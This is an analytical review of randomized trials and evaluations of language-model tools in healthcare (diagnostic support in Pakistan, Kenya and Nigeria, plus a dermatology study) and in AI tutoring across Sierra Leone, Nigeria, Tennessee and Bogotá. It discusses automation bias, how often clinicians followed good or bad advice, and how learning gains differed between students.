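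Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured how often 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries made each error. The physicians answered each question alone, then saw an answer and its sources from an assistant built on Llama-4 Scout, and could revise their own answer. When they were wrong and the assistant was right, they failed to adopt its answer 36% of the time. When they were right and the assistant was wrong, they gave up their own answer 35% of the time. They were far from perfect at telling good advice from bad but clearly better than chance, and their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%.

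### When a human check is worth having

Beating chance is not always enough. In a hypothetical example, a model makes 100 suggestions, of which 90 are good and 10 are bad.

| Who decides | Good suggestions followed | Bad suggestions followed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody: the clinic follows everything | 90 | 10 |
| A nurse who follows half of everything | 45 | 5 |
| A nurse who follows 80% of the good and 20% of the bad | 72 | 2 |

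The second nurse has good judgement, but she rejects 18 good suggestions along with eight bad ones. If a bad suggestion does as much harm as a good one does good, the clinic would do better to follow every suggestion. Her checking helps only if the harm is more than 18 ÷ 8 = 2.25 times the benefit. That is plausible in medicine, where a wrong dose can kill and many good suggestions make only a small difference.

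The check becomes harder to justify as the model improves. If two of the 100 suggestions are bad, the same nurse blocks 1.6 of them and loses 19.6 good ones, so the check is worthwhile only if following a bad suggestion does more than 12 times as much harm as losing a good one.

### Planted errors in Pakistan

Two randomized trials in Pakistan tested doctors who had taken 20 hours of training in using AI. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports the earlier one, which Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Pakistani university LUMS led between December 2024 and May 2025. Doctors had 75 minutes to work through up to six vignettes. All of them could use conventional resources, and a randomly chosen group could also use GPT-4o. Graders scored each doctor's possible diagnoses, the evidence given for and against each diagnosis, and the proposed next steps.

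The 58 doctors who finished averaged 71.4% with the model and 42.6% without it. After adjustment, the difference was 27.5 percentage points (interval 22.8 to 32.2). The two groups took about the same time per case.

GPT-4o working alone still scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it. The doctors may have rejected some of its good answers, or asked it less useful questions than the researchers did. But in 31% of cases the doctors did better than the model. Qazi told LUMS that these cases involved warning signs and contextual details that the model seemed to have missed, so a doctor who always deferred to it would have done worse on them.

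An earlier trial with 50 physicians, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, found almost no benefit, with physicians scoring 76% with a language model and 74% without. Training alone can't explain the larger gain in Pakistan, because the comparison group there had the same training. The Pakistani trial therefore measures what access to the model adds for trained doctors. Its comparison group also started from a much lower score, which left more room to improve.

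*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the other trial, which ran from June to August 2025. Forty-four doctors diagnosed six vignettes and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half the doctors got the original recommendations, and the other half got versions in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six vignettes.

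| | Original advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

If the planted errors did not lower scores in the other three cases, they lowered the reasoning score by about 28 points in each case that contained one. Participants could choose whether to look at the advice, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% did.

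The training did not fully protect these doctors from bad advice. It may still have helped, but the trial cannot show this because it included no untrained doctors. The trial also had no group working without the model, so it cannot show whether partly wrong advice is worse than none.

Doctors in both trials worked on vignettes, with more than ten minutes for each case and no patient waiting. The advice also contained errors in half of the cases, far more than a usable clinical tool would make. Doctors may become suspicious of all later advice after spotting one bad error, but may stop checking after 50 good answers in a row. The rate of accepting wrong advice could therefore be higher or lower in a real clinic.

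### Severe alerts in Kenyan clinics

Clinicians with real patients in Nairobi erred mostly by ignoring good advice. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a 2025 randomized trial at Penda Health clinics. Penda's tool, AI Consult, used GPT-4o to read clinicians' notes as they wrote them. It showed green if it found no problem, yellow for a minor one and red for a serious one.

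Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with a red alert. They rated 91.8% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The table combines these ratings with what the clinicians did.

| Reviewers' rating of the advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and appropriate (918 alerts) | 20% | 58% | 22% |
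| Neutral (40) | 15% | 63% | 23% |
| Unsafe or inappropriate (42) | 21% | 38% | 40% |
| All (1,000) | 19.5% | 57.3% | 23.2% |

Clinicians followed 78% of the safe advice at least partly, compared with 60% of the unsafe advice. They filtered out unsafe advice only weakly, and were about as likely to follow it in full as they were safe advice. The 60% is imprecise because there were only 42 unsafe alerts, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 45% to 74%.

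The reviewers considered 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions unjustified, but in 487 of these 716 decisions the clinician followed part of the advice. For example, a clinician might have changed the drug but skipped a test that the patient could not afford, and the reviewers could not always have known the reason. Unrecorded reasons are less likely to explain the 232 alerts that clinicians ignored completely. The reviewers thought that only 18 of those decisions were justified.

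Unused advice may be one reason the trial found no clear improvement in patients' recovery. The review covered only red alerts, so it does not show how often the tool displayed green when something was wrong, or whether clinicians noticed.

An earlier version of AI Consult appeared to produce a much worse pattern, in which clinicians acted on potentially harmful advice more often than on beneficial advice. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had physicians review 1,469 consultations from July to September 2024. At the time, clinicians had to press a button to get advice from GPT-4o. The reviewers found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 consultations, and clinicians acted on them in 67 (58%). By the paper's count, clinicians acted on beneficial advice only 22% of the time, or about 25% if only explicitly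 helpful advice is included.

How the reviewers counted harmful advice may explain much of this difference. Agweyu and colleagues later audited the 37 cases with the most serious concerns. Many were matters of judgement, and most involved something the model had failed to correct, such as endorsing a wrong treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician "follows" such advice by changing nothing, whereas following good advice usually means changing the plan. Clinicians made no changes in response to the tool in 62% of consultations. Even a clinician who never read the advice would appear to accept some of the bad advice and ignore nearly all of the good. Follow-up reviews found no patients who had come to harm.

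Laziness or haste can also produce automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

Trust and confidence also affected how the Kenyan clinicians used the tool. Some told researchers they lost confidence in the tool after it gave advice that did not fit their clinic. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns*, which draws on interviews and focus groups with Penda's staff, warns that overconfident clinicians may not ask for advice when they need it. The 2025 version of the tool no longer relied on clinicians to ask for advice.

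### Which recommendations Nigerian health workers followed

In the Nigerian clinic study, health workers could revise their plans after reading GPT-4's comments. Abaluck and colleagues used GPT-5 to identify each change that GPT-4 recommended and judge whether the worker had made it. GPT-4 recommended an average of 3.8 changes per patient, and the workers followed 34% of them. Of all the recommendations, 53% would have brought the plan closer to the on-site doctor's, compared with 58% of those the workers followed. The workers therefore chose only slightly better than if they had picked recommendations at random.

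The paper's counts also allow a comparison by type of recommendation.

| Recommendation about | Followed if it moved the plan towards the doctor's | Followed if it moved the plan away |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 52% | 35% |
| Lab tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice to the patient | 34% | 11% |
| Symptoms and examination | 24% | 23% |
| All recommendations | 37% | 34% |

The workers were noticeably better than chance at judging recommendations about drugs and advice to patients, but could barely tell useful lab tests from useless ones. The overall gap is only three points partly because many of the model's useful suggestions were to question or examine the patient again, which workers seldom did, and many of its unhelpful ones were for tests, which workers often ordered.

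A worker can also follow advice incorrectly. In one case, the model's advice to a health worker was to start treatment only after a positive malaria test. The worker removed the test from the plan but kept the malaria drug, and the patient turned out to have malaria.

The doctor's plan is an imperfect standard for these rates, and the health workers also knew that their own plans would not determine anyone's treatment. They may therefore have considered each recommendation less carefully than they would have for a patient of their own.

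### Training, confidence signals and fewer suggestions

None of these studies randomly assigned health workers to receive AI training or not, so they don't show how much training helps. They do show that a general warning is not enough. The Nigerian workers had learned to treat the model's feedback as possibly wrong and to adopt only what they agreed with. Penda's clinicians had an orientation on the tool's limits, and the Pakistani doctors had 20 hours of training. More medical training might help more than further lessons about AI, since a worker who does not know when a urine test is useful cannot judge a suggestion to order one. But services often rely on health workers with short training because they have too few people with longer training.

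A confidence signal indicates how far the user should trust a particular answer. Citations can serve as one. Chanda and colleagues asked physicians whether each cited source supported the assistant's answer.

| | At least one source seemed to support the answer | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, assistant right: adopted its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, assistant wrong: gave up the right answer | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

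Physicians were more willing to accept an answer, right or wrong, when its sources seemed to support it. This was still useful on balance because such answers were right much more often, but the few wrong ones did harm. The comparison wasn't randomized, and physicians who already found an answer convincing may have been readier to see support for it. A numerical confidence score would probably have a similar effect, so it would help only if it was usually high for right answers and low for wrong ones. Developers would have to check this on local cases, since a model without information on a clinic's malaria rate can give a wrong answer about a fever a high confidence score.

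The red alerts in Kenya indicate how serious the clinician's mistake might be, not the model's confidence, which can be low for a serious problem or high for a trivial one. Showing severity and confidence separately might help a clinician decide which alerts to check first.

Fewer suggestions would give health workers less to sort through. The prompt used in Nigeria already included an instruction to be concise, yet eight of 18 health workers said the responses were too long and wordy. Random cuts would remove good advice along with bad, so a developer would need to cut the kinds of suggestion that users have trouble judging. In Nigeria, recommendations for lab tests are the obvious ones to cut. Per 100 patients, workers followed about 18 test recommendations that brought their plans closer to the doctor's and 22 that took them further away. Removing all test recommendations would be a small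 improvement by this count, but it would also remove advice that had spared some patients an unnecessary malaria test. A rule that allowed only certain tests for certain symptoms might keep more of the benefit.

Another option is to have people decide before they see the model's advice. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. But the physicians in the dermatology study and the health workers in Nigeria both decided first and still accepted a good deal of wrong advice. Deciding first could also make people more reluctant to change their answer when the model is right.

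Explanations reduce over-reliance when checking an answer is much easier than working it out, according to the same review of research. This is a reason to prefer suggestions that come with a quick test. A health worker can confirm in a minute that a child is breathing too fast, but has no similarly quick way to check a bare recommendation to "consider pneumonia".

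## Which students gain from AI tutoring

Unlike a health worker, who can use a good suggestion without learning anything from it, a student has to manage without the tutor later, so the outcome measure is usually a test taken without the model. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes an experiment in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but then did worse in exams without it. A version restricted to tutoring-style guidance avoided this harm. The tutors in the trials below were all set up in roughly that way, to give hints and ask questions instead of supplying answers.

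### Teacher-led lessons in Sierra Leone

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), written with the education organization Fab AI, reports a randomized trial in 12 government-supported junior secondary schools in Port Loko District. The trial enrolled 1,763 students aged 13 or older in 48 mathematics classrooms. Half of the classrooms, chosen at random within schools and grades, used Guided Learning, a tutoring mode of the Gemini app, in two of their four weekly lessons. The others kept their usual lessons. The programme lasted eight weeks in each classroom, between October and December 2025. Students used Gemini 2.5 Pro and, after an update partway through, Gemini 3.0 Pro.

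In these lessons, teachers introduced the topic, gave students a first prompt to type, and led a class discussion at the end. In between, students worked in pairs on a shared tablet or computer. One typed while the other took notes and helped think, and they swapped roles each lesson. The teacher walked around helping pairs who were stuck. Teachers in both groups had taken the same one-day training. Each school also had a field monitor who charged the devices and dealt with technical faults, which was probably important because nine teachers later complained about the internet or the power supply.

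Students in the Gemini classrooms scored 0.258 SD higher on the last test than those in the other classrooms, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.027 to 0.488. A gain of that size would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The estimate covers the 1,423 students who took both the first and the last test. The interval is wide for so many students because those in the same classroom share a teacher, so the trial has only 48 largely separate comparisons. The Gemini group started slightly behind, and without an adjustment for starting scores, the estimate is 0.216 SD and its interval includes zero.

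Google equates the eight-week gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra learning. The figure is so large mostly because students in poorer countries typically learn little in a year, about 0.15 to 0.2 SD by this conversion.

Google was testing its own product, but the researchers registered their plan in advance, and a separate firm, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which students had used Gemini. Students used Gemini in place of ordinary lessons, so extra teaching time cannot explain the gain.

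### How the gain depends on the starting score

Students who were already good at mathematics gained more. The effect was 0.195 SD larger for each additional SD of baseline skill, with an interval of 0.074 to 0.315. The estimated effect for a student is

**0.250 + 0.195 × (starting score, in SDs above or below average)**

| Starting score | Estimated effect (SD) |
|---|---|
| 1 SD above average | 0.250 + 0.195 = 0.445 |
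| Average | 0.250 |
| 1 SD below average | 0.250 − 0.195 = 0.055 |
| 1.28 SD below average | 0.250 − 0.250 = 0 |

If scores are roughly bell-shaped, at most about one student in ten starts as low as the last row.

The estimates in the lower rows are uncertain. If the errors in the two estimates behind the formula are unrelated, the interval for a student one SD below average runs from about −0.19 to 0.30. The formula also assumes a straight line, and that line depends mostly on the many students near the middle, so the true effect for the weakest students could level off at a small gain instead of falling to zero. A test with few easy questions could also miss what these students learned.

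An effect of zero would mean that the Gemini lessons worked as well as the ordinary ones, not that a student learned nothing. The formula gives negative effects for students below −1.28 SD, but these come from extending the line to the few students at the bottom and do not show that the tutor harmed anyone.

The results by grade are more worrying. The estimated effect was −0.078 SD in grade 7, with an interval that just excludes zero, and 0.351 SD in grade 8. Only 16 of the classrooms were in grade 7, and estimates from so few classrooms often look more precise than they are. Both grades took the same tests, so the younger students may have started with lower scores, which could partly explain the difference between grades. The grade 7 result is weak evidence of harm, but a good reason to report younger students separately in the next trial.

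### After-school English in Nigeria

De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, evaluated a World Bank programme in nine public schools in Benin City. In June and July 2024, first-year senior secondary students, typically aged 15, could attend twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks. They worked on English in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4. Each session began with a prompt from the teacher, and the pairs could then ask their own questions. About half of the eligible students volunteered, and a lottery assigned 657 of them to the programme and 671 to a comparison group.

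Students with a place scored 0.31 SD higher on a final test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI. The effect on the English part was smaller, at 0.24 SD (0.23 in the paper's abstract), but that part is the fairer measure because the comparison group had no chatbot sessions. The students also scored 0.21 SD higher on their regular English exam, which covered the whole year's material.

These estimates are uncertain. Only 64% of the students with a place and 50% of the comparison group took the final test. A calculation that allows for the unequal dropout still gives an overall effect of between 0.26 and 0.33 SD, but leaving out one large school cuts the effect to 0.16 SD. The comparison group also got no extra lessons, so some of the gain may come from up to 18 additional hours of supervised English. De Simone and colleagues doubt that the extra hours explain the whole gain, because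 extra teaching in large groups usually has little effect.

The paper also estimates how the effect on the total score differed between students.

| Student | Estimated effect (SD) |
|---|---|
| Earlier exam score 1 SD below average | 0.311 − 0.151 = 0.16 |
| Earlier exam score 1 SD above average | 0.311 + 0.151 = 0.46 |
| Boys | −0.04 |
| Girls | −0.039 + 0.420 = 0.38 |
| Household wealth index 1 point below average | 0.305 − 0.113 = 0.19 |
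| Household wealth index 1 point above average | 0.305 + 0.113 = 0.42 |

The programme therefore seems to have widened the gaps between students with higher and lower earlier achievement, and between richer and poorer students. If the effect changes linearly with earlier achievement, it would reach zero only for students about two standard deviations below average, so most weaker students probably still gained.

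Girls had been behind boys, so their larger gain would narrow the gap. De Simone and colleagues urge caution about this result because one girls-only school with low earlier scores seems to have influenced it. The estimate for boys is also very imprecise, with an interval from about −0.38 to 0.30, because more than three-quarters of the students were girls. In Sierra Leone, the effects for girls and boys did not clearly differ.

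Stronger students attended slightly more sessions, but this explains little of their advantage. One extra SD of earlier achievement was associated with 0.37 more days of attendance, and each day added about 0.033 SD. The extra attendance therefore accounts for about 0.012 SD, less than a tenth of the 0.151 SD advantage.

In both countries, the students who were already ahead gained most, much as the stronger business owners did in Kenya. If two students start two SD apart, the tutor would widen the gap between them by an estimated 0.39 SD in Sierra Leone and 0.30 SD in Nigeria. The pattern may predate language models, since Oreopoulos and Low cite evidence that weaker students also learn less per hour from Khan Academy's ordinary practice software.

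### Reading, typing and working in pairs

In the Sierra Leone trial, students who had done badly on a reading test at the start gained about as much as the others, even though the tutor taught through text. The difference was −0.027 SD per SD of reading skill, with an interval from about −0.15 to 0.09. In focus groups after the trial, 11 teachers did describe problems with reading or writing. Some students miscopied the question from the board, and some could not follow Gemini's long replies.

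Pairing students could reconcile the two findings, because a pair needs only one good reader. Nine teachers said they had paired stronger students with weaker ones. This may help the weaker student follow the lesson, but it may also leave the stronger one to do the thinking. Taking turns at the keyboard ensures only that both students type. Because the students shared devices, Google could not link conversations to individual scores, so it is impossible to tell from the logs which happened. Neither trial compared pairs with students working alone.

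Gaps in students' mathematics may matter more than gaps in their reading. One teacher said that some students did not know their times tables. A hint about simplifying 12/18 does little to help a student who cannot see that 6 goes into both numbers. The training showed teachers how to state the grade level in their prompts, which probably produced lessons that suited students working at that level. The design allowed teachers to give weaker pairs an easier prompt, but Google does not report how often they did.

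Lack of experience with computers may explain part of the gap in learning gains between richer and poorer students in the Nigerian programme, which was often one of the first times that the poorer students had used a computer. Many students struggled to create accounts in the first weeks, and the researchers' observations suggest that the first few days added little learning. A student who spends two weeks of a six-week programme getting used to the computer loses a third of it. Two weeks would matter much less in a year-long programme, so the gap by wealth might shrink, but the gap by mathematical skill might not, because a student who lacks the basics could fall further behind with each new topic.

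### Students who seldom ask

A tutor that waits for questions depends on students noticing that they are confused and putting it into words. Oreopoulos and Low tested this kind of tutor in 18 Tennessee middle schools over two school years, from 2024 to 2026. Students who were behind in mathematics practised on Khan Academy in small supervised groups. They could open its AI tutor, Khanmigo, with one click.

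Nearly all the students tried Khanmigo, but few used it much. In the second year, the median student messaged it on a third of practice days and in only 17% of exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Of the students' messages, 39.4% were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, 24.2% were clicks on suggested prompts, and 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Bare answers are not necessarily a bad sign, since a tutor that asks questions will get them, but students rarely began a discussion themselves. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the chat open automatically, which had no detectable effect on how often students used it.

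The programme raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about the gain expected from the practice software without AI. The trial found no clear difference in gains between students with low and high starting scores, but its estimates were too imprecise to rule out a large one. Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) describes a separate study in two high-poverty American districts, where children used an AI literacy tutor too little for the researchers to tell whether it worked.

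These schools are American, so their rates of use may not apply to Sierra Leone or Nigeria. But they show that students may not ask for help even with free access, scheduled time and an adult in the room. In Sierra Leone, the teacher supplied the first question and made the conversation part of the lesson. Conversations there averaged about 15 messages, counting both sides. Novelty may also have helped. Teachers described students rushing to class, but eight weeks is too short to know whether that would last.

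An AI tutor that starts the conversation does not necessarily help the weakest students, as the Sierra Leone results show. It reaches students who never ask questions, but a student can still answer Gemini's questions without following the explanation.

### What the teacher contributes

Google says the teachers were as essential as Gemini. This is plausible, but neither the Sierra Leone nor the Nigerian trial tested it, because every classroom with a tutor also had a trained teacher. However, De Simone and colleagues cite a trial in Ghana in which students studied independently with an AI mathematics tutor on a phone for an hour a week and gained 0.36 SD. Teacher support may therefore not be necessary for every tutor, but the gains in Sierra Leone and Nigeria are weak evidence of what a student would learn from an app at home.

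Support also takes up teachers' time. Two of the teachers in Sierra Leone said they were overwhelmed by students calling for help from all sides. A confident student may call more often than one who is lost. If so, the teacher's attention could widen the gap it was supposed to close, unless the teacher deliberately visits the quiet pairs first. Researchers could test this by giving every classroom the same tutor and randomly assigning some teachers to start with the students who had scored lowest.

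In a trial in Bogotá, teachers rather than students use the AI. Barrera-Osorio and Muñoz-Morales (2026), in *Complementing Teachers*, are studying ShaIA, a lesson planner built on a language model, in public schools in low-income areas. A mathematics teacher describes the class, including any migrants or students with disabilities, and picks the 10 to 15 factors that seem most relevant, such as attention or number sense, from a list of 35. ShaIA then suggests activities and teaching strategies for students with different needs. Struggling students don't have to ask for help, but the teacher still has to know who they are and carry out the plan.

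Tests in November 2025, about three months after the programme began, showed a gain of about 0.2 SD. This estimate comes from only 29 of the 158 schools, and the researchers did not choose those 29 at random. Some schools had declined to take part, and the researchers gave a few of their places to schools from the comparison group. Where schools kept their original lottery assignments, the estimates were 0.06 and 0.13 SD, and neither could be distinguished from zero. The paper's abstract gives a range of 0.2 to 0.4 SD, but the upper figure relies on comparisons within very small groups of schools. About 76% of the teachers with access had used ShaIA at least once.

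There are no results yet by sex, migration status or starting score. The researchers expect larger gains for girls and migrants. In mathematics on Colombia's school-leaving exam, girls score 0.25 standard deviations lower than boys, and migrants score 0.22 lower than local students. The researchers planned the final tests for late 2026.

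## Why paper reviewers and on-site doctors disagreed in Nigeria

The quality of a health worker's plan is harder to measure than a student's learning, which a test score measures fairly directly. Researchers often don't know what the patient had, and many patients recover whatever the plan, so researchers usually ask experienced doctors to judge the plan from the notes. In the Nigerian clinic study, Abaluck and colleagues had two groups of doctors rate some of the same plans. The doctors who had examined the patients saw little benefit from the LLM's feedback, while academic doctors who had only the written records saw a large one.

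### Two plans for every patient

The study covered 660 visits to the two Kano clinics. At each visit, one of the 21 health workers wrote a plan and could revise it after reading the LLM's comments. An on-site doctor then wrote a separate plan and treated the patient. The health workers' plans could include conditional treatments, such as a malaria drug to be given only after a positive test.

Research staff also offered tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with matching symptoms, unless the doctor had already ordered them. The results came after the patient had left, so they could not influence the doctor's choice of tests. The doctor then read the results and rated the health worker's original and revised plans, which were labelled "A" and "B" in random order.

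Both plans concern the same patient and come from the same health worker, so differences between patients cannot distort the comparison. The doctor may know about a symptom that the health worker missed, which would make both plans look worse but shouldn't favour either.

The ratings cover fewer than 660 visits because of two technical faults. Until 25 February 2025, a software error always put the original plan first. The researchers discarded the ratings from those weeks, which left 491 visits. The survey server then had problems between 10 April and 10 May, and the team recovered only part of the data, according to the study's *Replication Package* (Abaluck, 2025). This is probably why the main ratings cover only 450 visits.

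Discarding the early ratings mattered because doctors found errors 2.7 percentage points more often in whichever plan they read first. If the revised plan had always come second, a 0.9-point improvement would have looked like a 3.6-point one.

### What the on-site doctors saw

The health workers changed the diagnosis in 41% of their plans, the tests in 33% and the prescriptions in 54%. The on-site doctors saw almost no change in quality.

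| On-site doctors' rating | Original plans | Change after feedback, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Any error | 64.2% | −0.9 (−4.0 to 2.2) |
| Risk of short-term harm | 52.4% | −1.8 (−5.1 to 1.5) |
| Risk of long-term harm | 8.6% | −0.9 (−1.9 to 0.1) |
| Needed drug missing | 38.3% | −2.5 (−4.9 to −0.1) |
| Wrong or unnecessary drug | 20.8% | +0.4 (−2.1 to 2.9) |

A plan had an "error" if the doctor thought the patient should receive any different care, even something as minor as advice to rest, so the 64% is not the share of dangerous plans. A drop of 0.9 points means about four fewer plans with an error out of 450.

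The feedback helped health workers fill some gaps. Besides the small fall in missing drugs, the share of plans that lacked care instructions fell 2.2 points from 41.1%. But most of the rewriting did not bring the plans closer to the doctors' own. In the full sample, 81% of original plans included a drug the doctor had not chosen, and 66% lacked one the doctor had chosen. The revisions lowered these shares by only 1.1 and 1.4 points.

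The doctors also estimated how much healthy time the patient would lose under each plan. They used a scale with reference points, such as two and a half hours for giving an adult an unnecessary antibiotic and 23 years for failing to treat septic shock correctly. The estimated loss averaged 1,018 hours, or about six weeks, under the original plans. It was 147 hours lower under the revised plans, but the interval runs from 840 hours lower to 545 hours higher.

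A few patients can dominate an average like this. One extra septic shock error would add 23 years to the total, or 448 hours for each of the 450 patients, which is three times the estimated effect. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues anticipated this problem in their 2025 analysis plan, *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?*, and chose yes-or-no measures as the main outcomes. One of these, which counted only the most harmful care plans, fell by about one point. If that fall is real, the tool's main benefit may be to prevent a few serious mistakes, but the study was too small to establish this.

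When the doctors guessed which plan the LLM had improved, they were right 58% of the time. They also gave better ratings to plans they believed the LLM had improved. This would have made the tool look better than it was, but adjusting for the guesses barely changed the results.

### The same 59 patients, judged from records

In September and October 2025, three academic doctors from Kano reviewed records from the study. They had four years of postgraduate training in family and community medicine. Two of them rated the plans for each of 59 patients, again without knowing which plan had been revised. They had the on-site doctor's notes and all the test results but had never met the patients.

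| Rating of the same 59 patients | Academic doctors: original plans | Academic doctors: change in points (95% interval) | On-site doctors: original plans | On-site doctors: change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 63.4% | −15.8 (−24.4 to −7.2) | 93.2% | −3.6 (−13.0 to 5.8) |
| Risk of short-term harm | 50.0% | −12.5 (−21.1 to −3.9) | 90.5% | −5.0 (−17.2 to 7.2) |
| Risk of long-term harm | 20.1% | −8.4 (−13.5 to −3.3) | 47.1% | −6.5 (−14.3 to 1.3) |

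The academic doctors also rated the revised plan as the less harmful one more often than the original, by 25.4 points. The on-site doctors chose the original more often, by 7.1 points, but that difference could easily be chance.

The researchers picked cases in which the on-site doctor had rated the original plan as very harmful or had rated the two plans very differently. That is why the on-site doctors found errors in 93% of these original plans, compared with 64% overall. Because of this selection, the academics' figure of 15.8 points can't be used as an estimate for all the clinics' patients.

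The disagreement is also less certain than it may appear from the table. The two groups' estimates for errors differ by 12.2 points (15.8 − 3.6). If the uncertainties in the two estimates are unrelated, the interval for that gap is about −0.6 to 25 points, which just includes zero. The gap in preferences is clearer, at 32.5 points (25.4 + 7.1), with an interval of about 6 to 59. The two groups nearly agreed on long-term harm.

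The academics and on-site doctors often rated the same plan differently. Agreement (kappa) between an academic and an on-site doctor was at most 0.06 for short-term harm, barely better than chance, and about 0.3 for long-term harm. Such disagreement is common in record reviews. *Changes in weekend and weekday care quality of emergency medical admissions*, a study of English hospitals, found that single reviewers were generally unreliable but averages over many records were much more dependable. In Kano, the academics still preferred the revised plans when the researchers analysed each academic's ratings separately, so the result doesn't depend on one generous reviewer.

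### What the laboratory tests showed

Laboratory tests provide a check independent of any doctor's opinion of a plan. The table covers patients whose status the researchers could establish from symptoms or a test. The researchers checked only women and girls aged seven or older for urinary infections, and only adults for anaemia.

| Share of patients | Malaria | Urinary infection | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
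| Had the condition | 2.6% | 4.2% | 10.9% |
| Test in the original plan | 54.4% | 7.6% | 9.1% |
| Test in the revised plan | 50.4% | 11.6% | 14.5% |
| Test in the on-site doctor's plan | 24.0% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Had the condition, but no test in the original plan | 0.3% | 3.7% | 10.0% |
| Had the condition, but no test in the revised plan | 0.5% | 3.4% | 9.8% |

The feedback led to fewer malaria tests and more of the other two, but the number of missed cases barely changed. The original plans included no test for 45 of the 49 patients with anaemia, the revised plans included none for 44, and the on-site doctors did no better.

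The health workers added 27 anaemia tests after the feedback, which found one case. Testing 27 patients at random would have found about three. The shortfall could be chance with so few tests, but there is no sign that the LLM picked out patients who were more likely to have anaemia. The 15 extra urine tests found one infection. At about 50 cents a test, it cost about $7.50 to find, which may be worthwhile.

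Some of these changes may come from the researchers' instructions rather than the model's judgement. The prompt limited malaria tests to fevers with no other explanation and recommended an anaemia test for long-lasting tiredness or dizziness. The study also ran in the dry season, when malaria is rare. Advice that avoids unnecessary malaria tests in March could lead health workers to miss cases after the rains. Even the reduction in testing is uncertain, since malaria testing fell by less than two percentage points in the visits after 25 February.

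Missing fewer cases would matter only if it led to better treatment. The researchers counted how often a plan would treat a patient for one of the three conditions when the patient didn't have it, or fail to treat it correctly when the patient did. This happened in 7.4% of checks with the original plans and about 7.0% with the revised ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### The dispute over blood pressure

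When the researchers reread the 59 cases, the disagreement between the academics and the on-site doctors appeared to come mostly from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, so the laboratory tests cannot settle it. The LLM's feedback had changed the care planned for these patients, and the academics expected more benefit from the extra care than the on-site doctors did.

The paper's appendix includes an example of such feedback. A woman had a painful leg and a blood pressure of 163/107, and the health worker planned to give her naproxen, a painkiller that can raise blood pressure. The LLM recommended measuring again and, if the reading stayed high, treating her blood pressure before giving the painkiller. But the researchers had instructed the LLM to give high blood pressure low priority unless there were signs of severe heart disease, so the academics may have given it credit for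 advice the researchers had tried to discourage.

The academics may have been right. They had more training, and high blood pressure can do serious damage over years without causing symptoms. A busy doctor may focus on a patient's painful leg and give too little weight to the risk of a stroke ten years later.

There are also good reasons to trust the doctors who met the patients. According to the prompt, vital signs were hard to measure accurately in this setting and return visits were rare. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that the on-site doctors may have thought the treatment would not work, would not help with the problem the patient came in with, or was not what the patient wanted.

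An invented example shows how much the rating can depend on one such belief. Suppose blood pressure tablets save a patient 20 days of healthy life if she takes them for years, but cost her the equivalent of two days in side effects and wasted money if she soon stops. A reviewer who expects 80% of patients to continue would value the prescription at

**0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 2 = 15.6 days**

A doctor who expects only 10% of patients to keep taking their tablets would value it at 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 2 = 0.2 days, or almost nothing, even if the doctor and the reviewer agreed completely about the medicine. The researchers could find out whose estimate was closer by checking how many patients were still taking their tablets after six months, but the study did not follow patients for that long.

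One result fits the blood pressure explanation poorly. If the academics mainly saw more long-term benefit, the two groups should have differed most on long-term harm, but they differed least there. The estimates are too imprecise for this to count strongly against the explanation.

The academics had more training than the on-site doctors and had not seen the patients, and either difference could explain the disagreement. Researchers could test this by giving the same records to ordinary clinic doctors who had not met the patients. If those doctors also preferred the revised plans, the on-site doctors' contact with patients would probably explain the disagreement. If they saw little improvement, the academics' training would be the more likely explanation.

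### Why written notes can mislead reviewers

The academics may also have rewarded better notes rather than better care. *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025) raises this concern about its own results. Busy clinicians often write down only the next steps, and when they see a comprehensive plan, they may add things they already intended to do. Some of the revisions in Kano may have been like this, and the health workers said the feedback improved their documentation in almost every case.

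However, the on-site doctors rated the same notes, so fuller writing alone cannot explain why only the academics were impressed. It could still have contributed to the disagreement if the on-site doctors were better at telling which additions were useful. Suppose a health worker writes that a child has a fever and plans a malaria test. After reading the LLM's feedback, the worker adds the correct dose, advice about fluids and a list of warning signs. The new plan looks better on paper, but a doctor who found an ear infection when examining the child knows that both plans miss it.

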